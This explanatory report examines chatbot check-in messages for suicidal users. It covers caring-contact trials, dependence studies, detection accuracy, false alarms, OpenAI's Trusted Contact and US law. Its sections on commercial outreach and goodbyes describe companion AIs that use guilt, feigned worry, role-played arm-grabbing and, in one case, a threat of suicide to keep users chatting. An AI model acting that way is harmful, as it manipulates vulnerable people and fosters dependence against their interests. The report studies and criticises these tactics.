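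Check-ins could make users dependent on a chatbot, meaning that they find it hard to cut back or that it displaces other people and care. Letters carry little risk of this because recipients can't get more whenever they want. A chatbot answers at any hour for as long as the user keeps writing, so even a rare check-in can start a conversation that lasts all night.

The trials of letters, calls and texts counted self-harm and deaths but did not measure dependence on the messages. The closest evidence is people's later use of health services, and it is mixed. People sent the Newcastle postcards had fewer psychiatric admissions, and caring texts did not change soldiers' emergency visits. But after adjustment, people given aftercare in Taiwan returned to hospital for self-harm more often, and veterans who got cards started outpatient mental health care at a higher rate.

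But service use is a poor measure of reliance. A veteran who starts seeing a therapist has done what the senders hoped for, and someone who stops going to hospital may be well or may have given up on getting help there.

### What commercial outreach looks like

In 2025, Meta tested follow-up messages from chatbot characters that people had built with its AI Studio software. The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* and Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* draw on a Business Insider report about training documents from Alignerr, a data company working for Meta. A character could write first only to someone who had sent at least five messages within 14 days. It could send one follow-up and had to stop if the user did not answer. It also had to stay positive and avoid sensitive topics unless the user had raised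 them.

In one sample message, a film-loving character asks whether the user has discovered any new soundtracks and offers ideas for a movie night. According to the documents Engadget quotes, the project would benefit users and "ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention".

Meta's rule of stopping after one unanswered message protects people from pestering, but it would ruin a caring contact programme. Motto kept writing to patients who never replied, and under Meta's rule their letters would have stopped after the first. The five-message threshold also limits follow-ups to people who already use the character a lot, so someone who wrote once that they wanted to die and then closed the app would not get one.

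Meta declined to tell Business Insider which of these features were already public, and it is unclear from either report whether the messages became a standard part of Meta's products.

Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, push harder to keep users engaged. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five of the most popular in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. A researcher followed a script on new accounts, left each app unused for periods of 4 and 25 hours, and recorded any notifications.

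All five apps nudged users to return regularly, for example by sending notifications or having the character express worry about their absence. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for their first visit each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it for turning on notifications. Linky sent many unsolicited messages without making clear whether they came from people or AI characters.

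Motto sent caring letters because the patients had been in danger, while the app sends its message of worry because the user has stayed away, even though the wording can be almost the same. The audit covers only the first days of a new account, so it can't show how often the apps message established users or how those users react. Rauh and colleagues also expect the apps to keep changing.

### Messages that delay a goodbye

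Researchers have closely measured one retention tactic, which apps use at the end of a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user in six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. The team collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app, and two of the researchers judged them.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation to prolong the chat, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59.0% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and, unlike the others, sold no premium add-ons at the time. So companies can build a warm companion that doesn't manipulate people into staying, though one app is too few to show that the business model was the reason.

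The team then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got a randomly chosen reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Says it wants to add "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
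| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to exist solely for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues summarize the effect as up to 14 times more engagement. The multiple is so large because people who got a plain goodbye sent almost nothing. The most effective reply lengthened a single chat by 82 seconds, among paid participants who were not selected for being in distress.

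For check-ins, why people stayed matters more than how long they stayed. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 chats in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of those people had repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. A company that judged check-ins by the number of replies would count annoyed and polite users as successes. It might also learn to write "I've been thinking about something you told me", which makes the reader curious, instead of "No need to reply".

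For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had, between the ages of 18 and 25, been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. In a much more extreme use of guilt, one companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted publicly about their experiences, so the study can't show how common such threats are. But a system that might make one shouldn't initiate contact with a suicidal person.

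### Whether regular contact creates dependence

In one of the largest trials of regular chatbot use, researchers at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores on these measures at the start.

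These associations were small, and the researchers did not randomize how long people talked. Lonely people may have talked longer because they were lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether daily use made the average person more dependent.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the chatbot's manner instead. They adjusted the internal activity of one model to create five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

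People who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. But their emotional health was about the same as that of people who used the colder versions (difference 0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05). Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, and the very warm one put some people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. A check-in written in a chatbot's usual voice might therefore encourage more attachment than a plainer one.

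Kirk and colleagues also estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version of the AI instead of a colder one, one extra person came to want it more while liking it less. This is an early warning sign at most. Of all participants, 23% showed this pattern, and about a quarter would show it if both trends were random, so only the difference between the versions is informative.

The two trials had conflicting results on emotional conversations. In Fang's trial, people assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics. In Kirk's, people who discussed their feelings reported more reliance than people who discussed British politics. But Kirk's measure of reliance included wanting to talk to the AI about problems, which people assigned to discuss politics had less reason to want.

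A smaller trial found no sign that a companion app was unusually hard to give up. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for 10 minutes a day for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Four weeks after the trial, 40 of 65 people in the games group said they had kept playing, compared with 14 of 65 in the chatbot group who said they had kept chatting. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study of 149 people in which those who used a chatbot for emotional conversations became more attached to it but not more dependent.

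By this measure the word games were more habit-forming, but a habit is not the same as dependence. Someone can do a crossword every morning without seeing less of their friends. A trial of this size would also miss a serious problem that affected one user in a hundred.

An experiment in which people gave up AI provides clearer evidence that it can replace contact with other people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. Some said they had started asking friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked the AI.

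These averages may not apply to the people check-ins are meant for. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 users of the companion app Character.AI. Users with fewer close contacts were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and those who used it this way reported lower well-being. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Reddit posts of Replika users with those of similar people, and found that the Replika users wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts after they started using the app. Neither study shows that the apps caused these differences, because people may turn to a companion when their lives are already getting worse.

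### What the studies leave untested

Benchmarks test the chatbots themselves. *INTIMA* (2025) includes a category for replies that try to keep the user engaged, but it scores single replies. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations. An AI system played four different users, and in most of the 800 chats the user tried to form an increasingly close relationship with the chatbot. When the user became more attached and dependent and treated the chatbot more like a person, six of the eight models encouraged the relationship more than they did in ordinary chats.

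Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, ranged from 0.14 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of xAI's Grok. An Anthropic model played the user and was the main judge, which could have favoured Anthropic's models. Scores from a second judge, an OpenAI model, put the models in nearly the same order but changed the result of 10 of 24 planned comparisons. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps. It applies to models that were free to use in April 2026.

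None of these studies isolates the effect of a chatbot messaging first. The simulated user in *CoMPASS* always wrote first. Guingrich and Graziano reminded both groups to do their daily task, and Kirk's participants all followed the same timetable. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that everyone got daily reminders to chat in a trial with the same design as Fang's. A company could test this by giving all users the same chatbot, sending check-ins to a randomly chosen half, and comparing how often each half opened the app and spent time with other people.

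Until someone does this, the trials are mildly reassuring about a small number of check-ins. Their participants had about 20 to 28 conversations in a month, many more than Dana's four messages, with little measurable harm on average. The greater risk is that each check-in starts a new conversation, which could increase how often people turn to the chatbot. Participants in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, described behaviour suggesting that this frequency is a better sign of dependence than how long each session lasts.

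### When stopping does harm

Cutting back contact can also hurt someone who has little other company. In one survey that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology, but less than that of a pet. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' Reddit posts became sadder and contained more signs of poor mental health. If check-ins ended without warning, an isolated user might feel as if another person had lost interest in them.

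The results of Zhao's trial seem to contradict this, because two weeks without AI made participants less lonely and had no significant effect on their mood. But the researchers accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users. Only 3.2% of the conversations they collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

The letter and postcard trials give mixed hints about what happens when messages stop. In Tehran, the group that had received cards still reported fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts in the year after the cards stopped. In San Francisco, the letter group had more suicides than the other group after the last letter, but there were too few suicides to show that ending the letters did harm.

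Stopping check-ins could harm users, which is a reason to end them gently but not to continue them indefinitely. Motto's letters became less frequent before they stopped. A chatbot could space out its messages in the same way and tell the user at the start when the last one will come.

### Separating care from retention

| Decision | A message meant to care | A message meant to retain |
|---|---|---|
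| Who gets it | People who asked for it or were in danger | Frequent users, or users who have drifted away |
| Schedule | Fixed, limited and gradually rarer | More frequent when use falls |
| Wording | Complete in itself | Hints at something more inside the app |
| If nobody answers | The next message comes as planned, without reproach | Guilt, worry or a reward for returning |
| Where it leads | To a person or service, or nowhere | Back to the chatbot |
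| How the sender judges it | Less self-harm, more contact with people | Opens, replies and time spent |

If every mention of suicide triggers a check-in message, someone who mentions it every night will get one every day, and may learn that being in crisis brings a kind message. Motto sent his letters on a fixed schedule, whether or not the patient was doing well. A chatbot could start a short series of messages after the first crisis and not add to it after later ones, while still responding fully whenever the user writes.

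A company can also make its motive easier to trust by giving up the commercial benefit of check-ins. It could put the whole message in the notification for users who choose that, include no link to the app, and leave check-ins out of its engagement targets. De Freitas similarly suggests that designers of companion apps keep the features that give comfort, such as reliable availability and empathy, and remove guilt appeals and pretended distress when users leave.

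Legal limits on retention tactics mostly protect children, including those in the new Washington and New York laws. California already requires companion chatbots to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. These reminders are also unprompted messages, but they encourage users to leave.

Adults have less protection. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, whether through manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. Keeping a user chatting for an extra eighty seconds would hardly count as significant harm, but threatening suicide to stop a suicidal user from leaving might.

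The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive notifications. Chen and Hiniker cite its case against Match Group, a dating company that used teasers such as "someone likes you" to draw people back or sell them subscriptions. A permanent order now restricts the company's deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and easier cancellation. A chatbot company would run a similar risk if its notification falsely implied that a person had been thinking about the user. But the Match order, as they describe it, targets deception, so it offers little protection against honest notifications that come too often.

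## Detecting danger and bringing in a person

Dana's check-in says "No need to reply", but Dana might answer that she does not expect to get through the night. Before a programme sends check-ins, the people running it need to decide who will read such a reply and what that person will do. The teams that ran the text-message trials did this, and their rules are a useful standard for a chatbot.

### Who reads the replies

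*Non-demanding Caring Contacts Number and Timing*, a University of Washington guide for organisations that want to send caring texts, reports that the vast majority of replies express thanks, return the good wishes or are something like a thumbs-up. A minority express distress or ask for help. Some of the people who send these receive no other service from the organisation, so the reply may be the only sign that something is wrong.

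Both Idaho trials rely on a crisis line. In *The SPRING Trial* (Radin, 2023), the Idaho Crisis and Suicide Hotline delivers the texts, and replies to people in the two-way group are unscripted. Everyone in the trial, including the usual-care group, also gets a list of services at the start and an offer to be connected immediately to 988, the US national crisis line.

If SPRING's staff learn that a participant is in crisis, they must put that person's safety ahead of the research. An independent clinician then reviews how they responded.

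Radin also chose to compare the groups by asking everybody the same questions after 3, 6 and 12 months, rather than by counting the suicide attempts staff heard about. Staff are in frequent contact with the two-way group, so they would hear about more attempts there even if attempts were equally common in every group. An AI company could easily overlook this problem. Users who answer check-ins will disclose more crises than users who receive none, so the check-ins could seem to cause the crises they uncover.

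People reply more slowly than software. The Washington guide says programmes commonly answer a participant's reply by the next business day if it shows no distress, and advises organisations to follow their existing crisis rules if it does. In Wright and colleagues' trial with veterans, staff answer during business hours. They remind participants that nobody reads messages at other times and that the team cannot provide crisis services.

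When a veteran's reply suggests suicidal thoughts, staff respond with support and crisis resources. In a crisis, they also offer to connect the person directly to 988 (a "warm handoff") instead of just giving them the number. If someone is planning an attempt and refuses to speak to a crisis line, the researchers and licensed clinicians decide together what to do. Participants know from the consent process that the team may contact clinicians or emergency services to save their lives.

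The guide warns that recipients may take an unanswered reply as a sign that the sender doesn't care or is a bot. A French trial, SIAM, avoided this problem by switching off replies. *Toward mHealth Brief Contact Interventions in Suicide Prevention* explains that the researchers wanted people to phone or meet someone instead. The texts began 48 hours after discharge, and each included a local crisis number. Switching off replies seems better than inviting ones that nobody will read over the weekend, provided that recipients know they can't reply.

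A chatbot can answer at 3 a.m., when Wright's team is asleep. But if a participant is in danger and refuses help, Wright's team can consult a clinician. A chatbot can do that only if its company employs one.

### How ChatGPT alerts a friend or parent

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the feature works, and each step has an obvious weakness.

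| Step | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | An adult user names one other adult in the settings | An isolated user may have nobody to name |
| Acceptance | The contact must accept an invitation within a week | The contact may decline or miss the invitation |
| Detection | Software flags talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern | Software may miss an indirect remark |
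| Notice | ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them | The user may stop confiding in ChatGPT |
| Review | A small team of trained people assesses the situation, aiming to finish within an hour | An hour may be too long |
| Alert | The contact gets a short email, text or app notification | The contact may be asleep or unsure what to do |

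The notice to the user is the best part of the design. It lets the user call the friend first, and nobody learns of the crisis without the user knowing. The drawback is that a user who doesn't want the alert can stop writing. Users can also remove their contact in the settings at any time.

The hour is OpenAI's target for its reviewers and does not include the time the friend takes to see the alert. An alert at that speed is probably fast enough for someone who has felt suicidal for weeks, but not for someone who is about to act. OpenAI presents the feature as an addition to crisis services, and ChatGPT still directs users to hotlines or emergency services when appropriate.

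The friend receives an alert that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, with a request to check in and a link to expert advice. The alert leaves out what the user wrote, which protects the user's privacy but means the friend cannot tell whether to ring now or send a message tomorrow. If the friend gets in touch, the user hears from somebody they chose, as supporters of the "bridge" approach want.

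OpenAI's announcement gives no figures on how many people use Trusted Contact, how often reviewers send alerts or how often the alerts are justified. The company later told NPR only that adoption was good. Even complete figures on alerts would not show whether the feature prevents self-harm, because people who name a contact probably have more support than people who don't. OpenAI could find out more by prompting a randomly chosen half of new users to name someone, then comparing everyone in the two halves, whether or not they named a contact.

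OpenAI offers alerts to parents or guardians who have linked their account to their teenager's, sent when the teenager shows signs of acute distress. An adult user picks the most suitable person to be alerted, but a teenager's alert goes to whichever parent linked the accounts, who may be part of what the teenager is upset about. The argument for telling parents is still stronger than for telling an adult's friend, because parents are responsible for the child and can arrange care.

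Other companies mostly respond within the chat. In March 2026, Partnership on AI held a workshop with AI companies, clinicians and people with lived experience. It has since grouped the companies' responses into six common types, and it lists handing users over to real-world care among the unsolved problems. Companies also struggle to apply clinical guidance that assumes two humans are talking. A nurse who is worried about a patient can ask them to wait while she fetches a colleague, but a chatbot user can leave by closing a window.

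### How well chatbots recognize danger

Trusted Contact and any automatic check-in depend on software detecting that something is wrong. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers found in searches that ended in December 2025. Chatbots were generally good at empathy and support but did not assess risk unprompted. They did worst when the risk was moderate or the user was vague about it, and often took several exchanges to suggest a crisis line or professional help. The leading commercial models did better than open-source models and many companion apps.

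A test by the company Mpathic found the same weakness. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays for the test, each 10 to 15 turns long. The six models tested usually handled explicit suicide risk well but struggled with subtler signs, and their advice tended to get worse in long conversations. Leading AI labs pay Mpathic to improve their models, so the company has an interest in finding problems it can help solve. However, Kelly's review supports its main finding.

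*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, is the most careful check on how to measure these skills. The researchers work for Spring Health, a mental health company that developed a safety test called VERA-MH. In this test, one AI system plays a user talking to a chatbot, and another grades the chatbot's responses. The researchers tested whether the AI grader agreed with clinicians.

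The researchers simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and a preview of Gemini 3. Three clinicians graded each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed possible risk and whether it guided the user to human care. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81.

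This does not mean that the judge was better than the clinicians, because a majority view leaves out one clinician's odd grade and so is easier to match than an individual's. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more grader, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. The judge seems to be about as consistent as a typical clinician, which is good enough for comparing chatbots. It is less reliable at catching individual dangerous replies. Depending on the model used, it missed 15% to 23% of the failings that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

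The chatbots noticed risk much more often than they followed it up. The clinicians faulted a chatbot for failing to notice risk in only 4 of their 270 grades (1.5%), but in 144 (53.3%) they faulted it for never establishing whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. A check-in system needs to find this out because Dana asked for a message only after she says she wants to die, and sounding sad doesn't meet that condition.

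These figures may make the chatbots look better than they are, because clinicians found the simulated users' way of communicating only "somewhat realistic". But companies have since released newer models, which may do better. Disagreement among clinicians is a more lasting problem. When two of them disagreed about a reply, the most common reason was that one considered it best practice and the other potentially very harmful. Nobody can set a precise standard for chatbots while experienced clinicians differ that much.

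Better detection also wouldn't guarantee better replies. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight language models replied to more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Some prompts stated that the post concerned suicide or self-harm. Others included instructions, written with clinicians, on how to acknowledge what the person had said, check their safety and help them find support.

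Labelling the post did not reliably make the replies safer, but the clinicians' instructions did, and they also made the models less likely to refuse to engage. The evidence is limited because most of the models were small and another AI system graded the replies. Still, it suggests that a company should put at least as much effort into how its chatbot responds after detecting danger as into detecting it.

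### When the user says no

Chatbots now suggest outside help almost every time someone mentions suicidal thoughts directly. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Its 2,550 scripted conversations opened with anything from a passive wish ("I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up") to a statement of intent. The first reply recommended a person or service in 99.7% of them. This is a clear improvement on the delays that Kelly and colleagues describe, though even the mildest opening line was easier to recognize than a passing remark in a long chat about work.

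The scripted user then refused each time the chatbot recommended help, up to ten times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. The researchers compared five pairs of older and newer versions, and in each pair the newer version stopped sooner. In OpenAI's two pairs, the newer version stopped after about half as many refusals as the older one.

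A chatbot can stop suggesting outside help and still pay attention to the danger. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, though they rarely mentioned outside help again. Gemini 3.7 Flash did almost the reverse. When the user changed the subject to medieval history, it asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A company could make its chatbot look safe or careless by choosing which of these behaviours to report.

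A user may refuse help because of a bad experience with a hotline or a fear that it will send the police. Repeating a phone number or dropping the subject does not address the reason for the refusal. Of the 8,818 replies that urged users to get help after they had refused it, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping them. People who learn to help others in a suicidal crisis practise asking this kind of question.

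Chatbots that stopped referring users sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. An earlier Claude model, Opus 5, replied to one refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere". The reply is kind, but it puts the chatbot in the place of the friend or counsellor the user has just declined to contact. If the chatbot also checked in the next morning, the user could come to rely on it alone.

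The next morning might still be a good time to raise the subject again. A user who refused help at midnight may feel differently after some sleep, and the chatbot could ask whether anything would make it easier to talk to someone. This would demand more of users than a caring contact alone, so they should have to opt in. Nepal and colleagues do not know how persistent a chatbot should be, and because their users were scripted, the study cannot show which approach leads people to seek help. They also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety systems that consumer apps may add.

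### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose OpenAI's estimate is right and 0.15% of users have a conversation in a given week that suggests suicidal planning or intent. Among 1,000,000 users, that is 1,500 people. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

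It would correctly flag 1,350 people and miss 150. But it would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only about 12% of the 11,335 people flagged would be at risk.

| Detector (invented) | At risk and flagged | At risk but missed | Not at risk but flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
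| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 1,350 | 150 | 999 | 57% |
| 60% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 900 | 600 | 999 | 47% |

Improving specificity helps most (second row). But a company usually does this by making the detector stricter, which also makes it miss more people at risk (third row).

In a laboratory test where half of the conversations involved suicidal users, 99% of the same detector's flags would be right, because there would be far fewer harmless conversations to misread. A company that advertises its detector's accuracy should therefore report the share of flags that are right among ordinary users.

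False alarms also add up over time. If a random 1% of users set off a false alarm each week, about 40% of users would set off at least one within a year. In practice, the same novelist or nurse would probably set off false alarms repeatedly, so fewer people would be affected, but each would get many unwanted messages.

Human reviewers can remove many of the false flags. If they confirmed 90% of the real cases in the first row and rejected 95% of the false ones, 1,215 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones would remain, so 71% would be correct. But the detector and reviewers together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk, nearly twice as many as the detector alone.

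Review also takes a lot of people. With the 900 million weekly users NPR used in its estimate, the detector in the first row would produce about 10 million flags a week. Reviewing them for five minutes each would take about 24,000 full-time staff. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so Trusted Contact must either have a much stricter trigger or cover a small share of users. If 1% of users had signed up, about 240 reviewers would be enough, though OpenAI would need some on duty at all hours to meet its target.

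### What a mistake costs

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. About 7.4 people are wrongly flagged for each one correctly flagged, so acting on every flag does more good than harm only if the average benefit to a person at risk is more than 7.4 times the average harm to someone who is not.

A gentle message could pass this test. Most people who wrongly receive "Thinking of you. No need to reply" will be puzzled or mildly annoyed. Suppose 5% of the 1,350 people at risk would otherwise attempt suicide in the coming months, and messages reduce this to 4%. Sending them would prevent about 13 or 14 attempts and result in 9,985 unnecessary messages, or roughly 740 for each attempt prevented. Many people would accept that ratio.

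However, the trials do not establish that a short series of automated messages has an effect of that size, and if they have none, even mild annoyance is not justified. The message must also not harm the people at risk. This should be checked, because in the American trial of online skills training, people offered the course harmed themselves more often. Other people may see the notification, so an unsolicited message should be vague enough to suit someone who was never in danger.

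A welfare check, in which police or other officials visit a person to see whether they are safe, is much harder to justify. With the first detector, officers would make 9,985 visits a week to people who were not at risk. The other 1,350 visits would be to people at risk, but would rarely come shortly before a suicide. If Robert Litman's estimate of three or four suicides per hundred people at high risk applied to this group, and the danger were spread evenly over two years, fewer than one of them would die in the following week. The danger is surely greater just after a crisis, but even if it were ten times greater, the 11,335 visits could prevent at most four or five deaths.

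A visit can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. Officers may force a door or take someone to hospital against their will, and neighbours may watch it happen. In October 2019, a police officer in Fort Worth, Texas, shot Atatiana Jefferson dead in her home after a neighbour saw her front door open and asked the police to check on her. She was not suicidal, so her death is not evidence of how often visits to suicidal people go wrong. But it shows that a well-meant request to check on someone who is in no danger can get them killed, and false alarms would send officers to thousands of such people.

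Some critics object to sending help without permission even when the risk is real. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) accuses the national crisis line of violating callers' consent and compromising their safety. Trans Lifeline is also defending its own hotline, which does not call emergency services without the caller's agreement. The report's glossary explains "automatic dispatchable location", which can reveal the floor or apartment a person is contacting a service from. Callers who fear being located this way may avoid the service or hide how bad things are.

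Police visits can also harm users whom officers never visit. If users learn that a chatbot may send officers, some will stop mentioning suicide, as Stacey Freedenthal predicts. The detector would then miss more people, including some who might have accepted a call from a friend.

None of this rules out emergency help. If a user says that they have already hurt themselves, an ambulance may be the only thing that can save them, and a needless visit would do little harm by comparison. Wright's team accepts this, but it involves outsiders only after it has offered gentler help and people who know the situation have discussed it. An AI company could follow the same order. Software could send a quiet message on its own, but a trained reviewer would have to approve an alert to a friend the user has chosen. Only a clinician who has tried to reach the user could call emergency services, unless a delay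 would clearly put the user's life at risk.

### What the law requires

US states' detection and referral laws for companion chatbots mostly cover the first few minutes of a crisis. State attorneys general generally enforce them, but according to Hanson, several states, including California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington, also let individuals sue. None of the laws sets a threshold at which a company must end a conversation.

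Several of the laws require companies to use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts. Hanson's main complaint is that nobody knows what this means. Researchers have tried analysing people's language and asking them short questions throughout the day, but they disagree about which signs matter most. Connecticut's law instead refers to "clinical best practices and expertise" for how a chatbot should respond, which Hanson thinks may be no clearer.

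The term "evidence-based" is confusing partly because it could mean that a method reliably recognizes when a sentence expresses a wish to die, that it predicts who will later attempt suicide, or that it leads to a response that makes an attempt less likely. Today's chatbots recognize a wish to die well when the user is direct. Predicting attempts is much harder, especially outside a clinic. Showing that a response reduces attempts requires trials like those researchers have run with letters and texts. A law that required only recognition would be practical, and companies could show compliance with a test like VERA-MH, as long as nobody took a good score as proof that the chatbot saves lives.

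The laws also let companies set the threshold, and companies will try to avoid whichever mistake costs them more. Where families can sue, one missed case could cost a company far more than thousands of false alarms, which encourages it to flag almost anything. Privacy law discourages flagging, because each flag is a guess about somebody's mental health. Washington has both kinds of law, so a company there could face complaints for inferring too little or too much.

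Most laws that require a suicide protocol also make companies report their total number of referrals. That total will be high if a chatbot offers a hotline after every gloomy remark and low if it misses indirect signs, but in neither case does it show whether anyone at risk got help. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, the user refused a referral in every conversation, yet an official report would count 2,550 referrals. Lawmakers would learn more from knowing what share of flags clinicians judged correct in a random sample, and how many users agreed to be connected to a person.

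Hanson suggests that regulators consider having people review cases that software may miss, and protecting companies that honestly try to balance safety with privacy. Both ideas are sensible, but a human reviewer has to read users' most private messages, and users should know that before they confide in a chatbot.

Nepal and colleagues point out that the laws do not specify what a chatbot should do after a user refuses a referral. Oregon's law comes closest, requiring further intervention if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. A duty to detect danger during a conversation gives the company a reason to infer that a user is suicidal, but it does not clearly allow the company to keep that inference and use it to send an unrequested message the next morning. New York's new law appears to forbid this for minors.
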